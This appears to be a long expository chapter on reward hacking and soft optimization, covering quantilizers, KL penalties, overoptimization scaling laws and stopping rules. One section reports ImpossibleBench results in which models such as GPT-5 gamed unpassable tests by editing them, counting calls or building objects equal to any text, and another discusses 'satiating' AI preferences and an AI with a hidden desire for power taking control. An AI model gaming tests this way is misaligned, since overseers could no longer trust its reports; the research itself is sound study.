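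Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. In 1,000 simulations with eight options, the aspiration was set at 1.0, the highest possible reward. When the aspiration was fixed, regret grew at a constant rate for as long as the simulation ran. A version that adjusted its aspiration had lower regret. It compares the best option so far with each of the others, and lowers the aspiration as evidence builds up that the others are worse. In the two-option example, an aspiration of 0.9 would still be 0.9 after 10 trials of the worse option, but would fall to about 0.832 after 50 trials and 0.806 after 100. At 0.806, the worse option would get only about 6 percent of the trials.

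The model doesn't include cheating, but it is easy to add. Suppose a third option is an exploit that always yields 1 and that the agent has never tried. Its share of the trials is zero, so its value is zero. An agent with an aspiration of 0.6 or 0.75 has a familiar option with a positive value, so it never tries the exploit. With an aspiration of 0.9, both familiar options have negative values, so the agent tries the exploit next, finds that it exceeds the aspiration, and keeps choosing it.

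Adjusting the aspiration would not prevent this. The adjusted level always stays slightly above the best average found so far, so an untried option still looks better than any already tried. The adjustment lowers regret by reducing wasted search, but only an aspiration that honest options can meet stops the search before it reaches the exploit. A designer who doesn't know what honest options can achieve may have to set the aspiration low and accept the loss, as with the agent that settles for 0.7.

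### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave language models targets they could not reach honestly. They took programming tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests, and had another model change the tests to contradict the description. If a function should return 4, for example, one altered version required 5, and another required both 4 and 5. The instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests unchanged, so a model could pass only by cheating.

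OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks taken from real software projects when one test was wrong, and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong test, it cheated on only 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests. Others used more inventive tricks that obeyed the letter of the instruction, such as writing a program that counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that would test as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

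More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the ExploitGym agents of 2026 show that cheating persisted as models became more capable.

When Zhong and colleagues let the models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33 to 38 percent, and the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent. They suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. A simpler possible explanation is that a model with more attempts has more chances to find a trick that works.

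Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, perhaps because they had to understand the code to cheat. This is a little like how the students lied more after near misses, but students who had made only three words in a round faced no technical obstacle to lying about it.

### Letting a model report failure

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated on the puzzles. When asked for a correct function, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each cheated more than 85 percent of the time on contradictory tests, whether or not the prompt also demanded that the function pass all the tests. A stricter prompt told them to stop if they found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not tailor the code to pass. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. The stricter prompt changed several things at once, but the comparison suggests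 that leaving a target out of the prompt is not enough and that a model also needs instructions for what to do when the target makes no sense.

On the larger software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time even with strict instructions of this kind. One reason may be that the set-up required models to keep going for a fixed number of turns and reported a failure after every unsuccessful submission. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that a model could submit to ask for human help and end the task at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only a little.

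This is the most direct evidence that relieving an impossible demand can reduce gaming. However, the experiment offered models an exit rather than a lower target, since no version counted passing most of the tests as success. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but did not prevent other ways of cheating. Both measures limit how a model can respond to an unreachable target, while the exit reduces its reason to cheat.

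Letting a model report that a task is impossible is harder in training, where the model learns from its rewards. Suppose a passing program gets a reward of 1, a failing one gets 0, and reviewers catch 20 percent of cheats and give them 0. On an impossible task, cheating gets 0.8 on average, so a report of failure would have to get more than 0.8 for the model to learn to prefer it. But the model would then also get more by giving up on a difficult task that it has an even chance of solving honestly, since an honest attempt gets only 0.5 on average. Someone therefore has to check whether the reported tasks really are impossible and give false reports a lower reward.

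### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

A recent proposal in AI safety, known as satiation, goes further and rewards an AI whether or not it succeeds. Training may have given the AI preferences that its developers did not intend but could easily satisfy. For example, it might mainly want a high score on each task. The developers would give it nearly the full score every time, unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. They could calculate these rewards without using them to change the deployed model, so they would give up little by granting them.

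With the numbers from the last example, suppose an honest attempt earns 0.9 if it fails and 1 if it succeeds. Cheating on an impossible task still earns 0.8 on average, which is now less than an honest failure earns. But if reviewers caught only 5 percent of cheats, cheating would earn 0.95 on average and be worthwhile again.

Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants. One method is to offer it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, and to raise the payment until it refuses the gamble. The developers would then pay at least that much throughout the AI's use, so that it has a lot to lose and little to gain by cheating. Supporters compare an AI with unmet wants to a hungry dog, which works hard for a trainer who controls all the food but is less reliable when the trainer is out of sight or there is food on the floor. AI systems may soon do research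 that people cannot check well, so they would often be working without effective supervision.

The payments resemble the slack in Cyert and March's coalition, where a firm gives its members more than it needs to keep them. A well-paid worker has something to lose by leaving, just as a satisfied AI has something to lose by getting caught. But an unhappy worker can resign openly, and managers then learn that the pay is too low. An AI that cheats undetected keeps both the payment and whatever it gained by cheating, and its developers get no such signal.

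In Schweitzer's experiment, students with an unpaid goal and students told to do their best all received $10 before they began, whatever they did. Nobody in either group could earn more by lying, yet more than twice as many of those with a goal lied at least once. The payment did not satisfy their wish to have met the goal. Satisfying an AI's preference for reward would similarly do little to stop it from gaming tests if it does so out of habit, or because it has learned to treat passing a test as the purpose of the task.

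It may also be hard to get an honest answer about what an AI wants, because the AI may not trust the offer or may expect developers to disapprove of its answer. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose a charity donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other.

A more serious objection is that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences could give worse ones more influence over its behavior. Suppose an AI mostly wants high scores but also has a weak desire for long-term power. Once it is assured of high scores, the desire for power may determine more of what it does. If the weaker desire were to be helpful, the same change would be an improvement. Developers would need to know which desire the AI had, which is much harder to establish than whether it wants high scores. Supporters of satiation accept that it would not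 restrain an AI confident that it could take control, and regard it as a temporary measure for systems too weak to do so.

Guaranteed rewards might also make an AI less useful. In the example, they cut the extra reward for success from 1 to 0.1, so a model that worked mainly for reward might stop trying after a few failures. Developers could train it to keep working hard anyway. But that training might teach it to care more about the extra reward, or to want more overall, much as Simon's house sellers raise their price when good offers come easily. The old guaranteed reward would then no longer satisfy it.

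## Choosing at random among good options

An agent with a target still needs a rule for choosing among the plans that reach it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed one in 2015. Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, picks at random among high-scoring actions, favouring those most common in ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

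### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer follows four steps:

1. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability. It might describe how often people would take each action in the same situation.
2. The agent ranks the actions by proxy score.
3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until they account for a fraction q of the base probability. If the last action would exceed q, the agent counts only part of its probability.
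4. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the base probability that it kept.

Suppose a robot's proxy is the amount of visible clutter it removes, and its base distribution describes how people deal with toys on the floor.

| Action | Proxy score | Base distribution | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the toys away | 10 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Push them under the sofa | 9 | 4% | 16% | 40% | 0 |
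| Put them all in the toy box | 8 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Put half of them in the toy box | 4 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave them | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the robot keeps the top 10 percent of the base probability. Throwing the toys away and pushing them under the sofa together account for 5 percentage points, and the other 5 come from putting them in the toy box. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, except that it never takes an action with zero base probability.

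The fraction refers to probability, not the number of options. If the robot thought of a thousand ways to throw toys away, it would be no more likely to throw them away, as long as the base distribution still gave those ways a combined probability of 1 percent.

### The limit on expected cost

No action in the table becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

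Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the proxy ignores. It can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of ordinary behaviour. If new toys cost €100, people who behave as in the table lose €1 on average. The robot loses €4 at q = 0.25, €10 at q = 0.1 and €100 at q = 0.01, and each of these losses equals the limit.

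The designer can use this result without knowing the cost function. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal for a designer who knows only that costs are never negative and who requires the expected cost to stay within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the cost function is. To meet this requirement, a rule must keep every action's probability within D(a)/q. If it exceeded the limit for one action, a cost function that was positive for that action alone would break the guarantee. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits by giving the top action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal only in its proxy score, and its true value may still be poor.

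Adding a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the proxy score does not give the same protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent that maximizes this sum can settle on a single action. If there are very many possible actions, that action's base probability may be close to zero, and its expected cost can then exceed the base cost without limit.

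### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose a quantilizer chooses among the answers in the earlier best-of-n example, where one in 1,000 is a worthless exploit with a huge score:

| q | Chance of picking the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer lets in too many mediocre answers if q is too large and leaves only exploits if q is too small. The best value here is slightly below 0.01, but a designer could not work that out without knowing how common exploits were. If the only way to score highly is to do harm, no q will give good results, and the designer needs another proxy.

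One alternative is to draw from actions whose scores are within, say, 10 percent of the highest. This lets in fewer mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only exploits are left to choose from. If the exploit scores 100 and the best honest answer scores 5, only the exploit qualifies.

Making the task easy to do safely may help more. A designer who wants an AI to make one paperclip can cap the score at one paperclip and leave steel wire and simple tools within reach. Many ordinary plans will then earn nearly the full score, and extreme plans will make up only a small part of the top fraction.

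The limit on expected loss also permits large losses if the exploit does serious harm. If each exploit destroyed 1,000 units of true value, the 0.1-quantilizer would lose 10 units per choice on average to gain about 1.2. Even the base distribution would lose 1 unit per choice on average, so it would be a poor model of safe behaviour.

Small risks also add up over repeated choices. At q = 0.1, an agent with a 1 percent chance of picking the exploit each time has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, of picking it at least once in 100 independent choices. An agent that sampled from the base distribution would have a chance of about 10 percent.

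### Best-of-n has a similar limit

Best-of-n can pick an answer only if that answer is among the n it draws. The chance of drawing a particular answer at least once is at most n times its base probability. By the same argument, the expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times the base cost, so n replaces 1/q in the bound.

A quantilizer makes better use of this allowance. Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer are both limited to 100 times the base cost, but in the exploit example the average true value is 1.60 for best-of-100 and 1.72 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer always chooses from the top 1 percent, while the best of 100 answers is sometimes mediocre.

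*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a simple way to approximate a quantilizer by sampling. The system draws N answers, ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, it picks from the top 10, which makes it nearly a 0.01-quantilizer. Drawing more answers brings it closer without raising the limit on harm. In the exploit example, a batch of 1,000 contains one exploit on average, so a random choice from the top 10 picks an exploit about 10 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for best-of-1,000.

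Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than one drawn from the original model. They prove that their method's guarantee does not get worse as more answers are drawn, while the guarantee for best-of-n eventually does. With the right number of answers, best-of-n is close to the best possible by this measure, and they expect it to remain the usual choice, so their method mainly protects people who draw too many. But win rate treats a catastrophic answer and a slightly clumsy one as equal losses. They show that a reward model can predict wins almost perfectly and still lead to an arbitrarily large loss of true value, so a designer worried about disasters should rely on the limit on expected cost instead.

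### Single actions or whole plans

An agent that works for hours can quantilize each action separately, or quantilize once over complete plans that include how it will respond to whatever happens. If the harms from different actions add up, quantilizing each action separately at q = 0.1 keeps the total expected harm within ten times the base level. This limit no longer holds if the harm depends on several things going wrong together.

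Suppose an accident happens only if three safety checks all fail, and people skip each check one time in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance of an accident is then one in a billion. If skipping a check raises the score, an agent that quantilizes each of the three choices at q = 0.1 skips each check one time in 100, which raises the chance of an accident to one in a million, a thousand times the base rate. An agent that quantilizes complete plans at the same q can raise the chance of an accident to at most one in 100 million.

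In an extreme example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. If buying and selling are equally likely under the base distribution, no single trade looks unusual, so a safeguard that checks each trade separately could miss a sequence that encodes a dangerous program. A quantilizer that chose whole sequences would almost never produce that exact sequence, because its probability under the base distribution is practically zero.

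Quantilizing whole plans is safer than quantilizing each choice separately, but it gives up a lot of performance. If a plan consists of 100 independent choices whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, quantilizing each choice at q = 0.1 raises the average score per choice by about 1.75. Quantilizing the whole plan at the same q raises it by only about 0.18, because a plan can reach the top tenth by being slightly better than average on most of its choices.

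In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen suggests building a plan one action at a time. The agent would choose each action with the probability a whole-plan quantilizer would assign it, given the actions already taken. This would preserve the limit for whole plans and let the agent respond to events. But the agent would have to estimate those probabilities at every step, and a commenter objected that the calculation can rarely be split into steps exactly.

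### Finding a safe base distribution

The limit on harm depends on the base distribution, so that distribution needs to be safe. It can come from records of people doing the task, and a model that imitates people can supply actions for situations the records do not cover. Language models already do something like this, but their training text contains fiction and bad advice as well as sensible behaviour. A model that imitates one person very accurately may predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

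Further training can also spoil a base distribution. If a model cheats in half of its attempts at a coding task and cheating gets the highest scores, every quantilizer with q at or below 0.5 will always cheat. The model that learned to copy a software library in the OpenAI training run would therefore be a bad base distribution, even with a large q.

Good actions may also be too rare in the base distribution. Suppose one chemist in a million would think of the right design for a drug. For a quantilizer to choose this design even one time in ten, q must be 0.00001 or less, which raises the limit on expected cost to 100,000 times that of the base distribution. An agent that worked by sampling would also have to draw about a million designs, on average, to find the right one. Gillen compares a 0.001-quantilizer based on human behaviour to a person whose ability is one in a thousand, but warns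 that this is very rough. The comparison suggests that quantilizers are better suited to tasks that skilled people sometimes do well than to tasks that nobody has managed.

A simpler version doesn't use human behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose reward signal is false in some situations. The agent picks at random among the situations where it observes a high enough reward. Suppose it observes a reward of at least 0.8 in 100 situations, but 5 of those rewards are false and their true value is 0. If the agent can stay in the situation it picks, it gets a true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average. An agent that maximizes observed reward might stay permanently in one of the 5 situations with a false reward. Choosing at random may give up a lot of observed reward, and it protects the agent only if most of the high rewards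 are real.

### When quantilization is the right rule

Quantilization has the best guarantee only under certain conditions. Carey divides an action's true value into its proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out, and assumes that demonstrations of the task lose no more than k on average through the hidden part. This means that the people demonstrating the task mostly get right whatever the designer's instructions leave out.

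| What the hidden part can do | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm but only limited good | Quantilization |
| Unlimited good but only limited harm | Maximizing or imitation |
| Unlimited good and unlimited harm | Imitation |

If the hidden part can only lower an action's value, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If the hidden part can also add as much as c to an action's value, this lower bound falls by (1 − q)c/q.

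Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can cancel out equally large harms in the average. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden harm, k, is 0. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions and loses 100 each time, while imitation would lose nothing on average.

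MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Everyday actions may well be like this if small events have large long-run effects. The conditions quantilizers need are easier to meet in a narrow task such as sorting invoices, where the score can include most of the benefits and the main worry is an unforeseen mistake.

Maximizing has the best guarantee only if the designer knows that the possible harm is limited. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee, but it can do no better than the demonstrations.

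### Setting q from the proxy's error

The guarantee also suggests how to choose q. A smaller q raises the average proxy score but increases the possible loss, k/q. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best values are:

| Average error of the proxy on ordinary actions (k) | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.94 |
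| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | about 0 |

If the average error is above 0.4, no q guarantees a positive result, so the agent should do nothing if doing nothing is worth 0.

Gillen develops this idea for a proxy that comes with a measure of its own uncertainty. For each plan, the agent has a probability distribution over the plan's possible true values. The designer tests these predictions on examples kept out of training to find an upper limit on their average error for ordinary behaviour. As with costs, selecting the top fraction q can multiply this limit by at most about 1/q. The agent then considers every assignment of true values that fits within the larger limit and chooses the mixture of plans with the best worst case. The agent optimizes harder as the evidence for the proxy improves.

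The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the agent also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain. Taylor's version doesn't exclude them, because it uses a single number for the average error instead of a separate measure of uncertainty for each plan.

This method depends on a good estimate of the proxy's error, and reliable upper limits can be much higher than the error itself. Gillen cites an image classifier whose theoretical limit was about 16 percent when its estimated error was 1.8 percent. In the table, overstating k by a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.1, cuts the guaranteed value by more than half. Underestimating the error is worse, because the agent then optimizes the proxy past the point where it is reliable. The estimate also has to come from behaviour like that in the base distribution. If the base distribution is drawn from one group of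 people's work, testing the proxy on another group's work reveals little about its error on the first.

A commenter warned that developers would always be tempted to lower q a little further, and might not notice the damage until they had gone too far. Gillen replied that developers would be slightly less tempted to change a value derived from measured error than one picked by hand. This seems a weak defence against commercial pressure, but a written calculation would at least let others see that someone had changed the value.

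*AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, examined why random choice should help. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs about true value does best by maximizing expected true value, because its beliefs already allow for error in high proxy scores. Choosing at random is useful because those beliefs may be wrong. In one of the team's examples, the proxy had several sources of error, and expected true value rose and fell more than once as the proxy score increased. A designer who removed only the options with the very highest scores would miss the earlier drops.

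### Tests in trained agents

Few people have built and tested quantilizers. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A quantilizer that chooses single answers is now easy to build by sampling from a language model, but choosing whole plans and obtaining a trustworthy base distribution are still difficult.

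Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley to reach a finish line, but it was rewarded for being far to the right. A trained maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of crossing the line. In the second, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which the designer did not want.

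To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of people doing each task by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the best ones. There were 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. The quantilizers achieved higher true value than the maximizers in all three tasks. But only the robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than a network that imitated all the recordings. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network.

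These results do not follow the theory closely. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, yet quantilization worked best on the robot. One reason may be a lack of pinball data, since the top 1 percent of recordings is about 4 examples for pinball and about 38 for the robot. The networks also only approximated the behaviour they were supposed to imitate, and the guarantee does not cover that error.

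More recent work has tested a softer form of random choice, which gives every candidate some chance but strongly favours high scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this method for language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tests it on simulated robot arms that considered 75 possible movements at a time. When the scoring program overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, the safe completion rate was 43.8 percent without any selection, 47.8 percent when the arm always took the top candidate, and 52.2 percent with the best soft setting. Random choice therefore roughly doubled the gain in safe completions. The rates of safety violations were 10.3, 9.5 and 7.2 percent respectively. When the program instead made random errors about the positions of objects, the best soft setting improved safe completion only from 44.5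 to 45.8 percent.

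## Limiting how far training moves a model

Engineers rarely build quantilizers, but they often use a looser version of the same idea. They start with a model that behaves acceptably and limit how far optimization can move it, by penalizing changes from the original model, stopping training early, or keeping n small in best-of-n sampling. Each method gives up some proxy score, and the designer has to decide how much.

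### The price of moving away

In RLHF, engineers usually train a language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over π's answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the reference model gave ten answers with equal probability and the trained model always gave the same one of them, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

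For any prompt, the best policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r/β), so a lower β favours high-scoring answers more strongly. Suppose the starting model gives a useful answer 20 percent of the time, an exploit 0.1 percent of the time, and a useless answer otherwise, and the reward model scores these at 1, 3 and 0 respectively.

| β | Useful answers | Exploits | KL divergence (nats) |
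|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.5% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 15% | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 77% | 5.06 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 99% | 6.80 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 gives more useful answers, but lowering it further to 0.3 eliminates that gain. The average score improves all the way down the table, so a designer who watched only that score would not notice the loss.

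In best-of-n, n does the job of β. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the original model is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.40 nats. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.91.

Two methods with the same KL divergence can offer very different protection against exploits. Best-of-10 can make an exploit at most ten times as likely, so one that began at 0.1 percent stays below 1 percent. A trained policy with the same divergence, 1.40 nats, could use that exploit about 29 percent of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on KL divergence keeps cheating rare only if the reference model rarely cheats and the limit is small.

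Best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the answers, so an exploit's inflated score gives it no advantage beyond ranking first. In the example, best-of-10 gives a useful answer 88 percent of the time and an exploit 1 percent of the time, which is much better than any β in the table.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far optimization can go before it does harm. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

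The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how useful the proxy is at first, and b measures how quickly it becomes misleading. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit results up to n = 60,000.

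With a = 1 and b = 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, best-of-n gives these results:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The score peaks at about n = 1,400, but the curve is so flat near the top that a designer who builds in slack by stopping at n = 100 loses only 6 percent of the best score and saves more than nine-tenths of the sampling. Stopping at n = 10 would lose more of the score.

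Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

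Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried different KL penalties in reinforcement learning. A penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would. At any given distance from the start, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

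By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, a designer can't assume that a penalty reduces overoptimization more than stopping training at the right time.

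Replacing the proxy during training should do more. If developers divide the same distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the fitted curve implies an extra gold score of b × d × log k. This assumes every new reward model is as good as the first and the stage distances sum to the total. Replacing the proxy reduces only the part of the error that grows with optimization, not ordinary noise.

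### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or related methods to train the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. Overoptimization still occurs with these methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

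*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's built-in KL penalty works properly only near the reference model. The training pairs come from that model, so they become less representative of the trained model's answers as it drifts away, and training can raise the probability of answers that nobody has compared. Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to produce, and cap the weights so that a few pairs cannot dominate. In their experiments this reduced overoptimization, especially when the built-in penalty was weak.

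### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation for the decline in the fitted curves. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of possible policies, which has flat walls because the environment limits what an agent can do.

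Training pushes the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a boundary of the set of possible policies, it has to move along that boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each later boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

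The earlier two-feature example works the same way, although its boundary is curved. The proxy x and the true value x + y point in directions 45 degrees apart. Starting from (3, 3), the machine increases x, which raises the total until it reaches the boundary at about (3.58, 3). It then moves along the boundary, at first losing 1.5 units of y for each unit of x it gains, so the total falls.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops as soon as the next step would gain less proxy reward, per unit of distance moved, than

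sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

In the example, that length is 1 and sin 45° is about 0.71. Each unit of distance adds 1 to x before the boundary and only about 0.55 just after it, so the machine stops at (3.58, 3), where the total is highest on this path. If the designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the machine would have continued to about (4.09, 1.58), where the total is 5.67, lower than at the start.

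Stopping early can also be a mistake. If only x had mattered, stopping would have left it at 3.58 when it could have reached 4.25. The rule stops training when any true reward within the allowed angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every such decline, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Since about four-fifths of the cases had no decline to prevent, the rule makes most sense where a decline would be intolerable. The designer also needs a way to judge true reward to estimate θ, and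 in a large system would have to estimate the occupancy measure from samples.

### What kind of distance to limit

A KL penalty in RLHF compares the answers or actions that two policies choose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for a different comparison in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

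One of their examples is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to manage traffic. Among human drivers, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks a highway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation observed among them does not reveal the problem.

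Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the correlation is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy reaches particular situations and actions than the base policy does. Each one has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over what the new policy does, minus 1.

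Suppose the new policy picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary answers. Each of these becomes ten times as likely, so χ² is 9. If scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is about 1.75. With a correlation of 0.9, the square-root term is about 1.31, so the true gain must be at least 0.5. Picking from the top 1 percent raises the proxy gain to 2.67 but the square-root term to 4.34, so the correlation alone no longer guarantees a true improvement, though one might still occur.

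Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy drew one answer in 1,000 from a set that the starting model produced one time in a trillion. Its KL divergence was only about 0.02, because KL depends on the logarithm of the increase, while its chi-squared divergence was about a million.

The other change is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy includes the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly smaller doses. Each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the glucose levels reached therefore detects the problem much better than a penalty on individual doses. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single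 answer, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. The table shows true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five runs:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
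| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
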